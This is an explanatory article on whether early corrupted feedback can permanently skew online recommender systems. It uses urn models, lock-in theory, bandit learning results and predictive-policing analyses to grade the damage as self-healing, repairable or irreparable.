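# Can early bad data corrupt a recommender for good? Path dependence in online learning systems

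## How an online recommender learns, and the claim that early damage lasts

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, news stories, advertisements or other items to show a user. To choose, it estimates what that user will like, based on users' past actions, such as clicking, skipping or watching to the end. Some recommenders learn from a fixed dataset and don't change until an engineer retrains them. An online recommender keeps revising its estimates while it runs, as new reactions come in.

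An online recommender partly produces its own training data, because it gets reactions only to the items it shows, and it shows the items that earlier reactions favoured. If the earliest recorded reactions were false, the system may stop showing the items for which honest reactions would have exposed the mistake. Some people conclude that early bad data damage a recommender for good. A more careful version of the claim is that the damage is "effectively permanent", meaning that recovery is possible in principle but takes longer than the system, the item or the user will be around.

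### One turn of the loop

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies a module of Yahoo's front page that had to pick a news article for each visitor. The system estimates how likely the visitor is to click on each article in the pool, then shows one, usually the one with the highest estimate. It records a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and uses the result to update its estimates before choosing an article for the next visitor. An article's average reward is therefore its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click.

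Current systems follow the same steps with far more machinery. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the process at the streaming service Yandex Music. When a listener skips a song, a stream processor groups that event with nearby ones into a session, waits at least 15 minutes, and creates a training sample by joining the session to a log of how much of the listener's history the model had when it picked the song. A trainer works through the samples and sends new weights (the numbers inside the neural network that turn a history into predictions) to the live service every ten minutes. The median time from a skip to a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. The system in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) also sends new weights every ten minutes, and *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar closed loop in live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily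 users.

This speed lets false records reach the model as quickly as true ones, but engineers want it because fresh data predict better. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) compared online with batch training on a live advertising model at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Online training scored 14 to 18% higher on each of seven days on a standard measure of how well a model ranks clicked items above unclicked ones.

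The recording step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a log records how some rule interprets users' behaviour, not whether they liked what they saw. In the short-video system behind *RECAP* (2026), a view counts as effective if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video, and any video that a user scrolls past sooner counts as a negative. A user who watches for eight seconds in disgust is therefore recorded as interested. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a reader who spends two weeks on articles about a friend's suspected illness. The tests come back clear, but articles about the illness may keep appearing in the reader's feed.

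Researchers call this circle a feedback loop. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, write it as A → R → A. At step t the system issues recommendations A<sub>t</sub>, collects ratings R<sub>t</sub>, fits its estimates to every pair (A, R) gathered so far, and uses those estimates to choose the next recommendations. The usual fitting method treats the pairs as independent, but each A after the first depends on earlier R, so the estimates are biased. Only completely random recommendations would avoid this, and they would be useless. The loop can also affect individual users and the whole population differently. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop in which the loop led individual customers to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total demand on fewer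 products.

### What the learner never sees

This gap in the data is known in learning theory as bandit feedback. The learner sees the reward of the option it chose and nothing about the others. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts a news website with an investor. The website learns whether a visitor clicked the headline it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked a different one. The investor puts a dollar into one stock each morning and gets full feedback, because by evening they can see how every stock changed. A shop setting prices falls in between. If a customer buys at ten dollars, the shop can infer that they would also have bought at nine, but not whether they would have bought at twelve.

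An example with two items shows how much this matters for early errors. Users click on item A 60% of the time and on item B 50% of the time. The recommender starts without these rates and estimates each as clicks divided by showings. Now suppose a fault records "no click" for A's first ten showings, whatever the viewers did. A's estimate is then 0 out of 10, when it should be about 6 out of 10. B's clicks are recorded correctly, so its estimate is about 5 out of 10.

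With full feedback, the false records do only temporary harm, because every new visitor adds an accurate record for both items. After n visitors, A's estimate averages 0.6n / (10 + n), which passes 50% once n exceeds 50. A busy site reaches that in seconds. Each false non-click takes five accurate records to outweigh, and the number rises as A's true rate gets closer to its rival's. If A's true rate were 51%, each false non-click would take fifty.

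With bandit feedback, the site gets the same fifty honest records only if it shows A fifty more times, and A's estimate is now zero. A greedy learner, which always shows the item with the highest current estimate, may never show A those fifty times. Other learners explore, meaning that they sometimes show an item with a lower estimate to learn more about it. The simplest scheme that Li and colleagues describe shows randomly chosen articles to a small fraction of traffic.

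### Where the preferences are kept

"Learned preferences" here means the recommender's estimates of what users want. A large system stores these estimates in three places, and an error behaves differently in each.

One place a false event can be stored is the user's profile. At Yandex Music, the profile is close to a plain list, with a long history of up to 8,192 events, rebuilt in batches, and a live record of the last 72 hours. A false event in such a list is a single identifiable entry and affects one person directly. It can also drop out over time. *RECAP* builds its profiles from a user's latest 500 effective views, so newer views eventually displace an old mistake.

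The system also learns a score for each item. On the Yahoo page, a click-through rate could serve as this score. Newer systems mostly use an embedding, a list of numbers that places the item as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), from TikTok, describes the widely used design in which the system also places each user in that space and retrieves the nearest items. Monolith keeps a separate embedding for each user and each item, copies recently changed ones to the live service every minute or so, and deletes those that have been inactive for a set period. A wrong item score affects everyone who might have seen the item. Correcting it takes new reactions to that same item, so bandit feedback causes the most trouble here.

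The last place is the set of weights that all users and items share. Nobody can find where ten false records are stored in a neural network, so nobody can delete them, but honest data from all users also update the same weights all day. These weights tend to change slowly. In 2022, ByteDance refreshed them once a day and the embeddings once a minute. Sona is also influenced by older data through a larger "teacher" model trained on a year of logs. The teacher scores candidate songs, and the live model learns to reproduce those scores, so a fault in last winter's logs could in principle still affect what listeners are recommended.

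Overall quality figures are a poor guide to damage in the first two places. Liu and colleagues calculated that when one of a thousand storage servers fails, a service with 15 million daily users loses a day of feedback from 15,000 of them. They accepted the loss because the model's overall quality barely changed. Their case involved missing data rather than false data, but false data can likewise make a feed thoroughly wrong for thousands of people while barely changing the average.

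### How early data go wrong

From here on, corruption means recorded feedback that differs from what the user's real reaction would have produced, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

Sometimes someone feeds a recommender bad data deliberately. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that keeps running searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never clicks on it. The advertisement looks unpopular, and a competitor's takes its place, just as happened to item A. Operators do defend against this. Sona's pipeline passes sessions through fraud and bot filters before they become training samples, and it also discards traffic served by its test models.

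Reviews can be manipulated in the same way. Lykouris and colleagues describe a restaurant recommendation platform where rivals post fake bad reviews of a new place. They also include diners' complaints from a few weeks when construction next door spoils the meals. This case is at the edge of the definition because the complaints are sincere, though they are a poor guide to the restaurant once the construction ends.

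The best-documented accidental case comes from Twitter's advertising system. A click on a video ad may come a minute, an hour or even a day after the ad appears, but the engineers found that delaying model updates by even five minutes could do serious harm. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard solution, which was to record every showing immediately as "no click" and add a positive record if a click arrived later. A clicked ad therefore appears in the data twice, once falsely as unclicked. The estimated click rate for an item with true rate p settles at p / (1 + p), so the estimates would be 37.5% for item A and 33.3% for item B. Both are too low, but they are in the right order. The order goes wrong at the start, when a new item's clicks have yet to arrive and all its records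 are negative. Ktena and colleagues tested training methods that correct for the false negatives, and in live experiments revenue per thousand ad requests rose by 55% over the uncorrected method.

A shared account corrupts data even when every play is recorded correctly. Suppose a family's only smart speaker is registered to the mother, but her ten-year-old uses it every afternoon. The log accurately records what the child enjoyed but attributes that taste to the mother. Smart speakers are vulnerable to this because a stream such as Yandex's My Vibe starts playing without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood, so the recommender relies mostly on the recorded history.

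Bad luck can distort the estimates in the same way as corrupted data, even though every record is true. If the system shows items A and B ten times each and logs every click correctly, B will still get more clicks than A about one time in four. Krauth and colleagues give an example in which even the ratings are typical. One user likes drama and horror, another likes drama and science fiction, and the system happens to show both a drama first. Both rate it highly, so the system shows more drama, gets more high ratings, and wrongly infers that they have identical tastes.

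### The claim as four premises

A Fox News guide to cleaning up social media gives a popular version of the claim. It warns that one curiosity click can reshape a feed "for weeks" and suggests a new account for X users whose feed "feels irreparable". Lykouris and colleagues give a technical version for one standard algorithm, which permanently drops an item once it looks inferior. They write that false data in roughly the first log T of T rounds can make the algorithm drop the best item, after which it "is not able to ever recover".

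Weeks and never are different lengths of time, and a feed on X is a different thing from a textbook algorithm. What the two versions have in common is a chain of reasoning with four premises:

1. Early false data shift the estimates.
2. The estimates decide which data come next.
3. Those later data never contradict the error.
4. Nothing in the learning rule, and no repair from outside, breaks the loop in useful time.

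The conclusion needs all four, and whether each holds varies from system to system. The shift in the estimates, for example, depends on how many records an item already has. Ten false non-clicks ruin the estimate for an item with no other records, but they would lower the estimate for an item with ten thousand genuine records only from 60% to 59.94%. Early bad data matters more because the estimates rest on few records at that stage.

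The recommender's estimates also don't always control what data it receives. Yandex Music offers search, curated playlists and editorial content next to its recommendations, so a listener can find a track that the recommender would never have offered. The second premise is closer to true when more of a service's traffic comes through the recommender.

The third premise is the least intuitive because it requires no further false data. Item B continues to get its true 50%, and those records contain no evidence about A. The drama lovers' ratings are sincere too. An error can persist indefinitely even when all the new data are accurate, if those data are about something else.

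The last premise is the broadest because it has to rule out exploration, forgetting (giving old data less weight, or none, as new data arrive), user resets, and retraining by engineers. What counts as "useful time" in this premise depends on what was damaged. A two-week recovery is a brief annoyance for someone who keeps an account for ten years, but it comes too late for a news story that people have stopped reading by then.

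## What path dependence, lock-in and irreversibility mean

Much of the vocabulary for lasting damage comes from economic history. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the history of the typewriter keyboard to argue that events long past, including accidents, can strongly influence how a sequence of economic changes turns out. He called such a sequence path-dependent. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complained that the phrase had become a trendy way to say that history matters, and he distinguished its meanings using urns of coloured balls. These urns suit recommenders because drawing a ball and then adding another of the same colour is about the simplest feedback loop.

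### A different path or a different end state

Page calls a process outcome-dependent if what happens next depends on what happened before, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes also depends on the past. Elected office in Early Stuart England, one of his examples, was outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. Men took turns in office, so who held a seat at any moment depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each eligible man held it about equally often.

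The claim that early bad data do permanent harm requires evidence that the system ends up in a different state than it would have reached without them. Showing that this week's recommendations depend on last month's clicks proves little, since that is true of any system that learns.

Page describes an urn in which the effect of a bad start fades. The urn holds balls marked A and B. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the other kind. If the urn starts with one A and eleven B's, B has 92% of the balls. Most draws at first are B's, so most of the added balls are A's, and B's expected share falls to about 52% by the time the urn holds sixty balls.

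### Ten false balls in a Pólya urn

In the Pólya urn, each draw adds a ball of the same kind as the one drawn. If each ball is a recorded click and each draw is a recommendation, the recommender picks items in proportion to their clicks so far. For simplicity, we assume that users like items A and B equally and click on whatever they see.

If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, B's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In general, with a balls for A and b balls for B at the start, B's final share follows the Beta(b, a) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x<sup>b−1</sup>(1 − x)<sup>a−1</sup>. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) applies this result to police patrols.

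If ten false clicks for B are added at the start, the urn holds one A and eleven B's, and B's final share follows Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 11/12, or about 0.92. The chance that B ends with less than half is (1/2)<sup>11</sup>, about 1 in 2,000. If the same ten balls go into an urn that already holds 500 of each kind, B's expected final share is 510/1,010, or about 0.505. Chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.016 in either direction, about three times as much as the false balls do.

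As with the ten false non-clicks earlier, the influence of false records depends on how few genuine records there are, not on how old the false ones are. Page notes that the order of past draws makes no difference in a Pólya urn once the counts are known. Three A's followed by a B leave the same urn as a B followed by three A's. He therefore doesn't count the urn as path-dependent and coins the term "phat-dependent" for processes in which the content of the past matters but its order doesn't. Common usage is looser, and "path dependence" here covers both kinds of process.

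### When the cause is gone and the effect stays

Suppose someone discovers the fraud after a thousand draws and takes out the ten false balls. Before the removal, the urn holds 1,012 balls, of which on average about 928 are B's. Afterwards it holds 1,002, about 918 of them B's, so B's share falls from 91.7% to 91.6%. The share barely changes because the false balls have already caused hundreds of genuine draws of B, each of which left a valid record.

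Hysteresis means that a state persists after its cause has gone, as a steel needle stays magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, report hysteresis in a simulated recommender, where switching to a setting that favoured diversity only partly reversed an earlier concentration of popularity.

Early data can permanently affect a system even after the system forgets it. Page describes an urn in which this happens. It works like the Pólya urn, except that the oldest ball leaves after each draw, so the total stays fixed. Eventually all the balls are of one kind. Suppose the urn starts with twelve balls, of which the oldest is a genuine A, the next is a genuine B and the other ten are false B's. The first draw has an 11 in 12 chance of being a B. If it is, the urn loses its only evidence for item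 A, and no later draw can bring it back. After eleven more draws all the false balls have left too, but the urn still holds only B's.

### Lock-in and slowness

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the standard account of lock-in. It shows how chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the model in detail.

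Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's preference is worth 2 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. As long as neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead rises or falls by one at random with each buyer. Once B leads by 21, even buyers who prefer A choose B, so A never gets another adopter. Arthur calls such a boundary an absorbing barrier. With these numbers, ten false adoptions of B at the start would cut A's chance of winning from 50% to 26%.

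He also explains why a small subsidy for A has no effect. When B is 100 adopters ahead, a buyer who naturally prefers A would need a subsidy of more than 8 points to choose A, and the required amount rises with each new adopter of B. A large enough subsidy drives B out of the market.

Arthur's model only partly fits recommenders. In his model, adoption improves a technology, so late buyers of B are choosing sensibly. Showing item B more often gives a recommender more data about B but doesn't improve B. A recommender stuck on B has too little data about A, and a run of accurate data about A could get it unstuck.

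Lock-in is a state that a system does not leave in normal operation, although a better one exists. A slow system eventually leaves such a state, but the two can look the same for years. In urn models, which one occurs depends on how strongly the draw favours the leader. Suppose the chance of drawing an item is proportional to its count raised to a power p, with p = 1 in the Pólya urn. At p = 0 the draw ignores the counts, and as p grows it comes closer to always picking the item with the most clicks. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* summarises the known results: shares even out when p is below 1, settle at a random value when p equals 1, and go almost entirely to one item when p is above 1.

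Each urn in the table starts with one A and eleven B's. The shares in the middle column follow the average path, which leaves out the randomness of individual draws.

| Power p | B's share once the urn holds 10,000 balls | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | Shares even out, with no permanent leader |
| 0.9 | 76% | Shares even out, but one item eventually leads for good |
| 1 | 92% | Shares settle at a random value |
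| 2 | Over 99% | One item gets every ball from some point on |

At p = 2 the start nearly decides the outcome. The next ball has a 121 in 122 chance of going to B, the one after that a 144 in 145 chance, and so on. Multiplying these chances together gives about a 91% probability that A never gets another ball. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that for any p above 1, an item holding more than half of an already large number of balls will very probably stay ahead.

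The row for p = 0.9 shows why recovery should not be judged by a single measure. The false advantage fades from the shares, but *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports that for any p above one half and up to 1, some item eventually takes the lead and never loses it. A "most clicked" chart could therefore keep the same item on top for ever, even as the two items' shares became nearly equal.

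Page also gives a general test for whether history can affect the long run, which he calls the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, then its long-run distribution is the same whatever its history. Anyone claiming that damage is permanent therefore has to show which condition fails. The Pólya urn fails the first because it keeps growing, so the number of possible states is unlimited. The twelve-ball urn has a finite number of states, but once all its balls are B's, it can't get back to any state with an A.

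The theorem puts no limit on how long it takes to reach equilibrium. Page notes that with a very large set of states, it may take so long that the equilibrium becomes "a meaningless prediction".

### Whether anyone is worse off

Path dependence can change where a system ends up without making the outcome worse. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees according to the loss involved, using the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats as an example. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless, which is first-degree path dependence. If Beta later proved better but nobody could have known it when they bought, the result was regrettable but not a mistake at the time, which is second-degree. Path dependence is third-degree if a better choice was known and feasible, then or now, and people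 failed to make it.

They accept that the first two degrees are common but are sceptical about the third. They argue that staying put is not a mistake if switching would lose more than it gains. They also accuse other writers of using evidence for harmless path dependence to support claims of avoidable loss.

That criticism applies to recommenders too. If two items are equally good, the skewed Pólya urn does not harm users, though it may harm the maker of item A. If A is better and the false clicks looked genuine, users lose out, but the operator made no avoidable mistake. Once the operator has good evidence of the fault and a repair worth making, leaving the fault in place is third-degree path dependence. Operators have an advantage over buyers in a market because a single company can change its recommender, whereas millions of video owners had to change format together.

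### Three grades of damage

For judging the claim about early bad data, it helps to grade damage by what it takes to end it.

Damage is self-healing if normal operation makes its effect negligible within a useful time. In normal operation, the learning rule runs as designed and receives ordinary reactions, and nobody intervenes. Damage is self-healing in the urn that adds a ball of the kind not drawn.

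Damage is repairable if normal operation won't undo it in useful time but an intervention can, such as resetting a profile, retraining a model or putting a dropped item back into circulation. The skewed Pólya urn is repairable, but deleting only the false balls is not enough. The operator also has to remove the later balls that the false ones caused, or start again. In the twelve-ball urn, the operator has to put back enough A's that they don't all drop out again.

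Damage is irreparable, or irreversible, if even a perfectly corrected model can't bring users or items to the state they would otherwise have reached. For example, correcting a platform's ratings will not reopen a restaurant that closed after a run of fake reviews. Every error also loses some clicks that can't be recovered, but the grade depends on what is still wrong after the error is corrected.

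Neither hysteresis nor lock-in by itself makes damage irreparable. Heating a magnetised needle enough removes its magnetism, and a single reset may free a locked-in recommender.

### When one item is better

So far the items in the Pólya urn have been equally good. If A and B instead have the earlier click rates of 60% and 50%, and we add a ball only when the user clicks, we get what mathematicians call a randomly reinforced urn. They study it as a way to assign patients in clinical trials. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (2009) shows that the share of patients who get the better treatment tends to 1, and *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the result to more than two treatments.

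However many false balls early bad data adds, the better item wins in the end, as long as it has at least one ball. But this can take a long time, as a short derivation shows.

Write A and B for the current counts. The urn shows item A with probability A/(A + B), and the user clicks with probability 0.6, so A grows on average by 0.6A/(A + B) per showing. B grows by 0.5B/(A + B). Dividing one by the other gives

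dB/dA = 0.5B / 0.6A = (5/6) × B/A.

The solution is B = cA<sup>5/6</sup>, where c depends on the starting counts, so the ratio B/A is cA<sup>−1/6</sup>. The ratio of the worse item's clicks to the better item's therefore falls slowly, and A needs 64 times as many clicks to halve it.

With one A and eleven B's at the start, c is 11, and A catches up with B when A<sup>1/6</sup> = 11. That takes 11<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 million, clicks for A and around 6.5 million showings in all. Individual runs can differ from this average path by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, because they depend heavily on A's first few draws. With 500 A's and 510 B's at the start, A catches up after only 63 more clicks for A, or about 210 showings.

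The gap in quality matters as much as the size of the urn. Starting from one against eleven, A would catch up at about 18 clicks if B's true click rate were 10%, but would need 11<sup>60</sup> clicks, a number with 63 digits, if B's rate were 59%. No recommender will run that long, even though the theorem still guarantees that A wins.

How long 6.5 million showings take depends on the traffic. A large platform might get through them in a day, so the damage would count as self-healing. A shop that makes a thousand recommendations a day would take almost eighteen years, so its recommender would need a repair.

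### Police patrols as an urn

Ensign and colleagues used these urns to analyse predictive policing software, which was already in use. Such software, including PredPol, uses past incidents to forecast where crime will happen and directs patrols there. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software uses what they find to make the next forecast. In the urn version, each area has its own colour. Drawing a ball sends an officer to the area of that colour, and an incident found there adds another ball of the same colour.

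When two areas have the same crime rate, the software's long-run estimate is a random draw from a distribution set by the starting counts, as in the Pólya urn, so it doesn't reliably converge to an equal split. When the rates differ, the area with more crime ends up with all the patrols, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. That outcome would be correct for a recommender meant to send all its traffic to the better item, but Ensign and colleagues count it as a failure because they want each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

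The researchers tested the model on data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn, and estimates of daily drug use served as the true crime rates. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100%. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate the software's limited memory, but the results were similar without this. Adding incidents reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even when these reports counted for half of the data and followed the true rates exactly.

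The proposed correction is to discard each record from an area with the same probability that the system had of visiting that area. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and out of every hundred visits, the software sends officers to the first area ninety times and the second ten times. The correction keeps one in ten incidents from the first area and nine in ten from the second, so both contribute as if they had received nine visits. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

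With the correction, the counts for items A and B grow in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5, however often the system shows each item. Starting from one A ball and eleven B balls, the counts become equal at 61 each after about 430 showings on the average path, compared with 6.5 million without the correction. The uncorrected urn took so long because its counts also reflected how often it had shown each item. The corrected urn settles at six A balls for every five B balls, so an operator who wanted to show mostly A would need a separate rule for using the counts.

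Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a version of PredPol, filtering the incidents fed into the software without changing the software itself. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true rates. Filtering kept them around the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

These simulations assume that officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might not work otherwise. It also needs officers to make some visits to every area, since an area they never enter produces no records to reweight. In a recommender, the correction would remove the lasting advantage of ten false clicks at the start, but it couldn't detect that a bot was still adding new ones.

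## Why a learner that never explores can keep an error for ever

A greedy learner never chooses an item while its estimate trails the leader's, however small the gap, whereas in a Pólya urn even an item with a single ball has some chance of being drawn next. The second and third premises of the permanence claim are therefore strongest here, because the estimates fully determine which data arrive, and those data are never about the item that the system got wrong.

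### The hot stove effect

Even so, some errors correct themselves under a greedy learner. Take items A and B again, with true click rates of 60% and 50%, and suppose the site has already estimated A's rate correctly. A fault credits B with 50 false clicks before its first real showing. B's estimate is now 100%, so the system shows B and collects real data that lowers the estimate. After n real showings, B's estimate averages (50 + 0.5n) / (50 + n), which falls to 60% at n = 200. The system then starts showing A again, and by that point the site has lost about 20 clicks.

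If the fault instead gives A 50 false non-clicks before A has any real records, A's estimate is 0 out of 50. Once a single visitor has clicked on B, B's estimate stays above zero however many later visitors ignore B, so the system never shows A again. It loses an average of one click in every ten showings for as long as it runs, or about 100,000 clicks in the first million showings.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They argued that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed becomes biased against options that at first looked worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Learning more slowly, less precisely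 or with a less reliable memory weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner more likely to stick with an option that really is poor.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when the learner samples the apparently inferior option less often instead of dropping it completely. For example, a site shows an item once, and the item's true click rate is 50%. If the user clicks, the site shows the item nine more times, and its estimated click rate then averages 55% (5.5 clicks in 10 showings). If the user doesn't click, the site shows it only once more, and the estimate averages 25% (0.5 clicks in 2 showings). Both first results are equally likely, so the average estimate across many such items is 40%, even though the site recorded every result correctly.

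### How often honest data mislead a greedy learner

In 1974, long before recommenders existed, the economist Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even if the seller's policy is optimal for someone who prefers early profits to later ones. Researchers call this incomplete learning, meaning that there is a positive probability that the learner tries the best option only a finite number of times, however long it runs. Lai and Robbins (1982) and Keskin and Zeevi (2018) proved that similar failures can occur in controllers that keep adjusting a setting using their current best estimates.

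These proofs showed that the probability of failure is positive, but not how large it is. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) went further. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, buy one and leave a review. Each product starts with N<sub>0</sub> reviews. If every customer picks the product with the higher average, the customers together behave exactly like a greedy learner.

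With one honest starting record per item, the failure is easy to see. A gets a non-click 40% of the time and B gets a click 50% of the time, so both happen 20% of the time, and A is then out for good. For larger N<sub>0</sub>, the older argument needed every one of A's starting records to be a non-click, which has a probability of 0.4<sup>N<sub>0</sub></sup> and soon becomes negligible. Banihashem and colleagues proved a much higher minimum. If Δ is the gap between the two true rates, the chance that no customer ever picks the better product is at least of the order of

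(1/√N<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>−cN<sub>0</sub>Δ²</sup>,

where c is a constant, provided that neither rate is close to 0 or 1. While the gap is smaller than about 1/√N<sub>0</sub>, the exponential factor hardly matters and the risk declines slowly as starting records accumulate. Beyond that point it can fall fast.

The theorem leaves its constants open, so it doesn't give an actual percentage for items A and B. A direct calculation does, by adding up the cases in which B starts ahead and its running average never again falls to A's:

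| Honest starting records per item | A's true rate | B's true rate | Chance that A never gets another showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | About 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% | About 0.6% |
| 100 | 51% | 50% | About 20% |

These figures leave out the runs in which A starts ahead but later gets so few clicks that the learner stops showing it, so the full risk is higher. In the last row, a greedy learner often stops showing the slightly better item, but each showing of the other item then loses only a hundredth of a click on average.

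### Why a few optimists help everyone

Real customers don't all go by the average, and Banihashem and colleagues allowed for that. They put a confidence interval around each product's average, a range that probably contains the true rate and narrows as reviews accumulate. Its half-width is √(η/n), where n is the number of reviews and a larger η makes the interval wider and so more likely to contain the true rate. Customers may rank each product by any number inside its interval, from the lower end for a pessimist to the upper end for an optimist.

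None of these behaviours removes the risk if η stays fixed. The minimum chance of failure shrinks roughly as e<sup>−cη</sup>, where c is another constant, so wider intervals can help a lot. Pessimism, however strong, gives the same kind of guaranteed minimum chance of failure as going by the average. To remove the risk, optimism has to grow with the number of customers T, with η around log T. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that ranks every option by the upper end of its interval, works this way.

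Moderate optimism may not be enough to recover from the 50 false non-clicks. With η = 1, the upper end of A's interval is √(1/50), or about 14%, far below B's 50%. η would have to be above 12.5 for A to be shown again. If η grows with the logarithm of the number of showings, A is eventually shown again, and the recovery time depends on how fast the interval widens.

Only some customers need to be optimists. Suppose each customer is one with some small probability q, and the others behave in any way that fits the intervals. The optimists keep trying the better product until it has enough reviews to show that it is better. Everyone reads the same reviews, so from then on the others can choose the worse product only a limited number of times. Making optimists ten times rarer raises one part of the guaranteed limit on losses tenfold, but that part doesn't grow with the number of customers. The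 other part does grow, in proportion to T × e<sup>−cη</sup>, so the few optimists still need to be very optimistic for the risk to vanish. For a recommender, this is an argument for exploring on a small share of traffic and letting every user benefit from the results.

People might also explore for selfish reasons. Someone planning to listen to music all evening has reason to try an unfamiliar song early, because a good find can improve their later choices. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether users together explore enough this way. Each user in their model makes m choices in a row, knows what all earlier users chose and experienced, and plans those m choices as well as possible. A user can also skip a turn, and choosing an item takes a little effort.

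For any fixed m, there is still a positive probability that users abandon the better item after a few tries, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. The proof uses the best case for an item with a bad record, in which a user tries it and every try succeeds. If even m − 1 successes in a row wouldn't raise the item's estimate above its rival's, no user has a reason to start with it.

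For example, suppose that users first consider every click rate for A equally likely, and then see the 50 false non-clicks. Their estimate for A is then 1/52. If they imagined m − 1 further clicks on A, their estimate would rise to m / (51 + m), which is still below 50% for any m up to 50. So even a user with 50 choices to make would not start with A.

There are exceptions. If rewards don't vary and a user with two choices cares only about the better result, the first user tries both items and learns which is better. If users can't skip turns and care only about their best result, someone who has already had a success loses nothing by exploring, and can pick at random. The guaranteed minimum chance of failure also shrinks exponentially as m grows. How the actual chance changes with m is an open question.

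### Decoys

So far, the learner could not use data about one item to judge the other. Most recommenders do share information between items, and this sometimes lets a greedy learner succeed. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when it does in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Regret is the reward lost compared with always showing the best item. They count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of showings, so that the average loss per showing tends to zero.

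The learner starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each with a rate for every item, and the true world is on the list. After each showing, the learner finds the world that best fits all the data so far by minimising squared errors, then shows the item that is best in that world.

Suppose the site knows that the rates of A and B add up to 110%. If the system keeps showing B, it learns that B's rate is 50%. A's rate must then be 60%, so the system can tell from B's data alone that B is the wrong choice. An inferior item is self-identifiable if knowing its true rate is enough to show that it isn't the best, and the problem is self-identifiable if every inferior item is.

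Without the known total, the list also includes a world in which B's rate is 50% and A's is 40%. Slivkins and colleagues call this a decoy, a world that gives the true rate for an inferior item but wrongly ranks that item first. A learner that acts on this decoy shows B, predicts clicks half the time and gets them half the time. More data about B can never distinguish the decoy from the truth. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when its list contains no decoy.

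The main theorem has two directions. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner succeeds whatever amount of starting data it has. Its expected regret after t rounds is at most

T<sub>0</sub> + (K/Γ)² × O(log t),

where T<sub>0</sub> is the number of starting records, K the number of items, and Γ the smallest non-zero difference between the true rate of any item and its rate in another world on the list. O(log t) means at most a constant times log t. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one record per item, there is a positive probability that it shows the decoy's favourite in every later round.

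The proof of success starts with an inferior item that the system has shown often enough for the item's average to be close to its true rate. The true world then fits all the data fairly well, and any world with a wrong rate for this item fits worse. The best-fitting world must therefore have the right rate for the item. Self-identifiability means that the item isn't the best in that world, so the learner stops choosing it.

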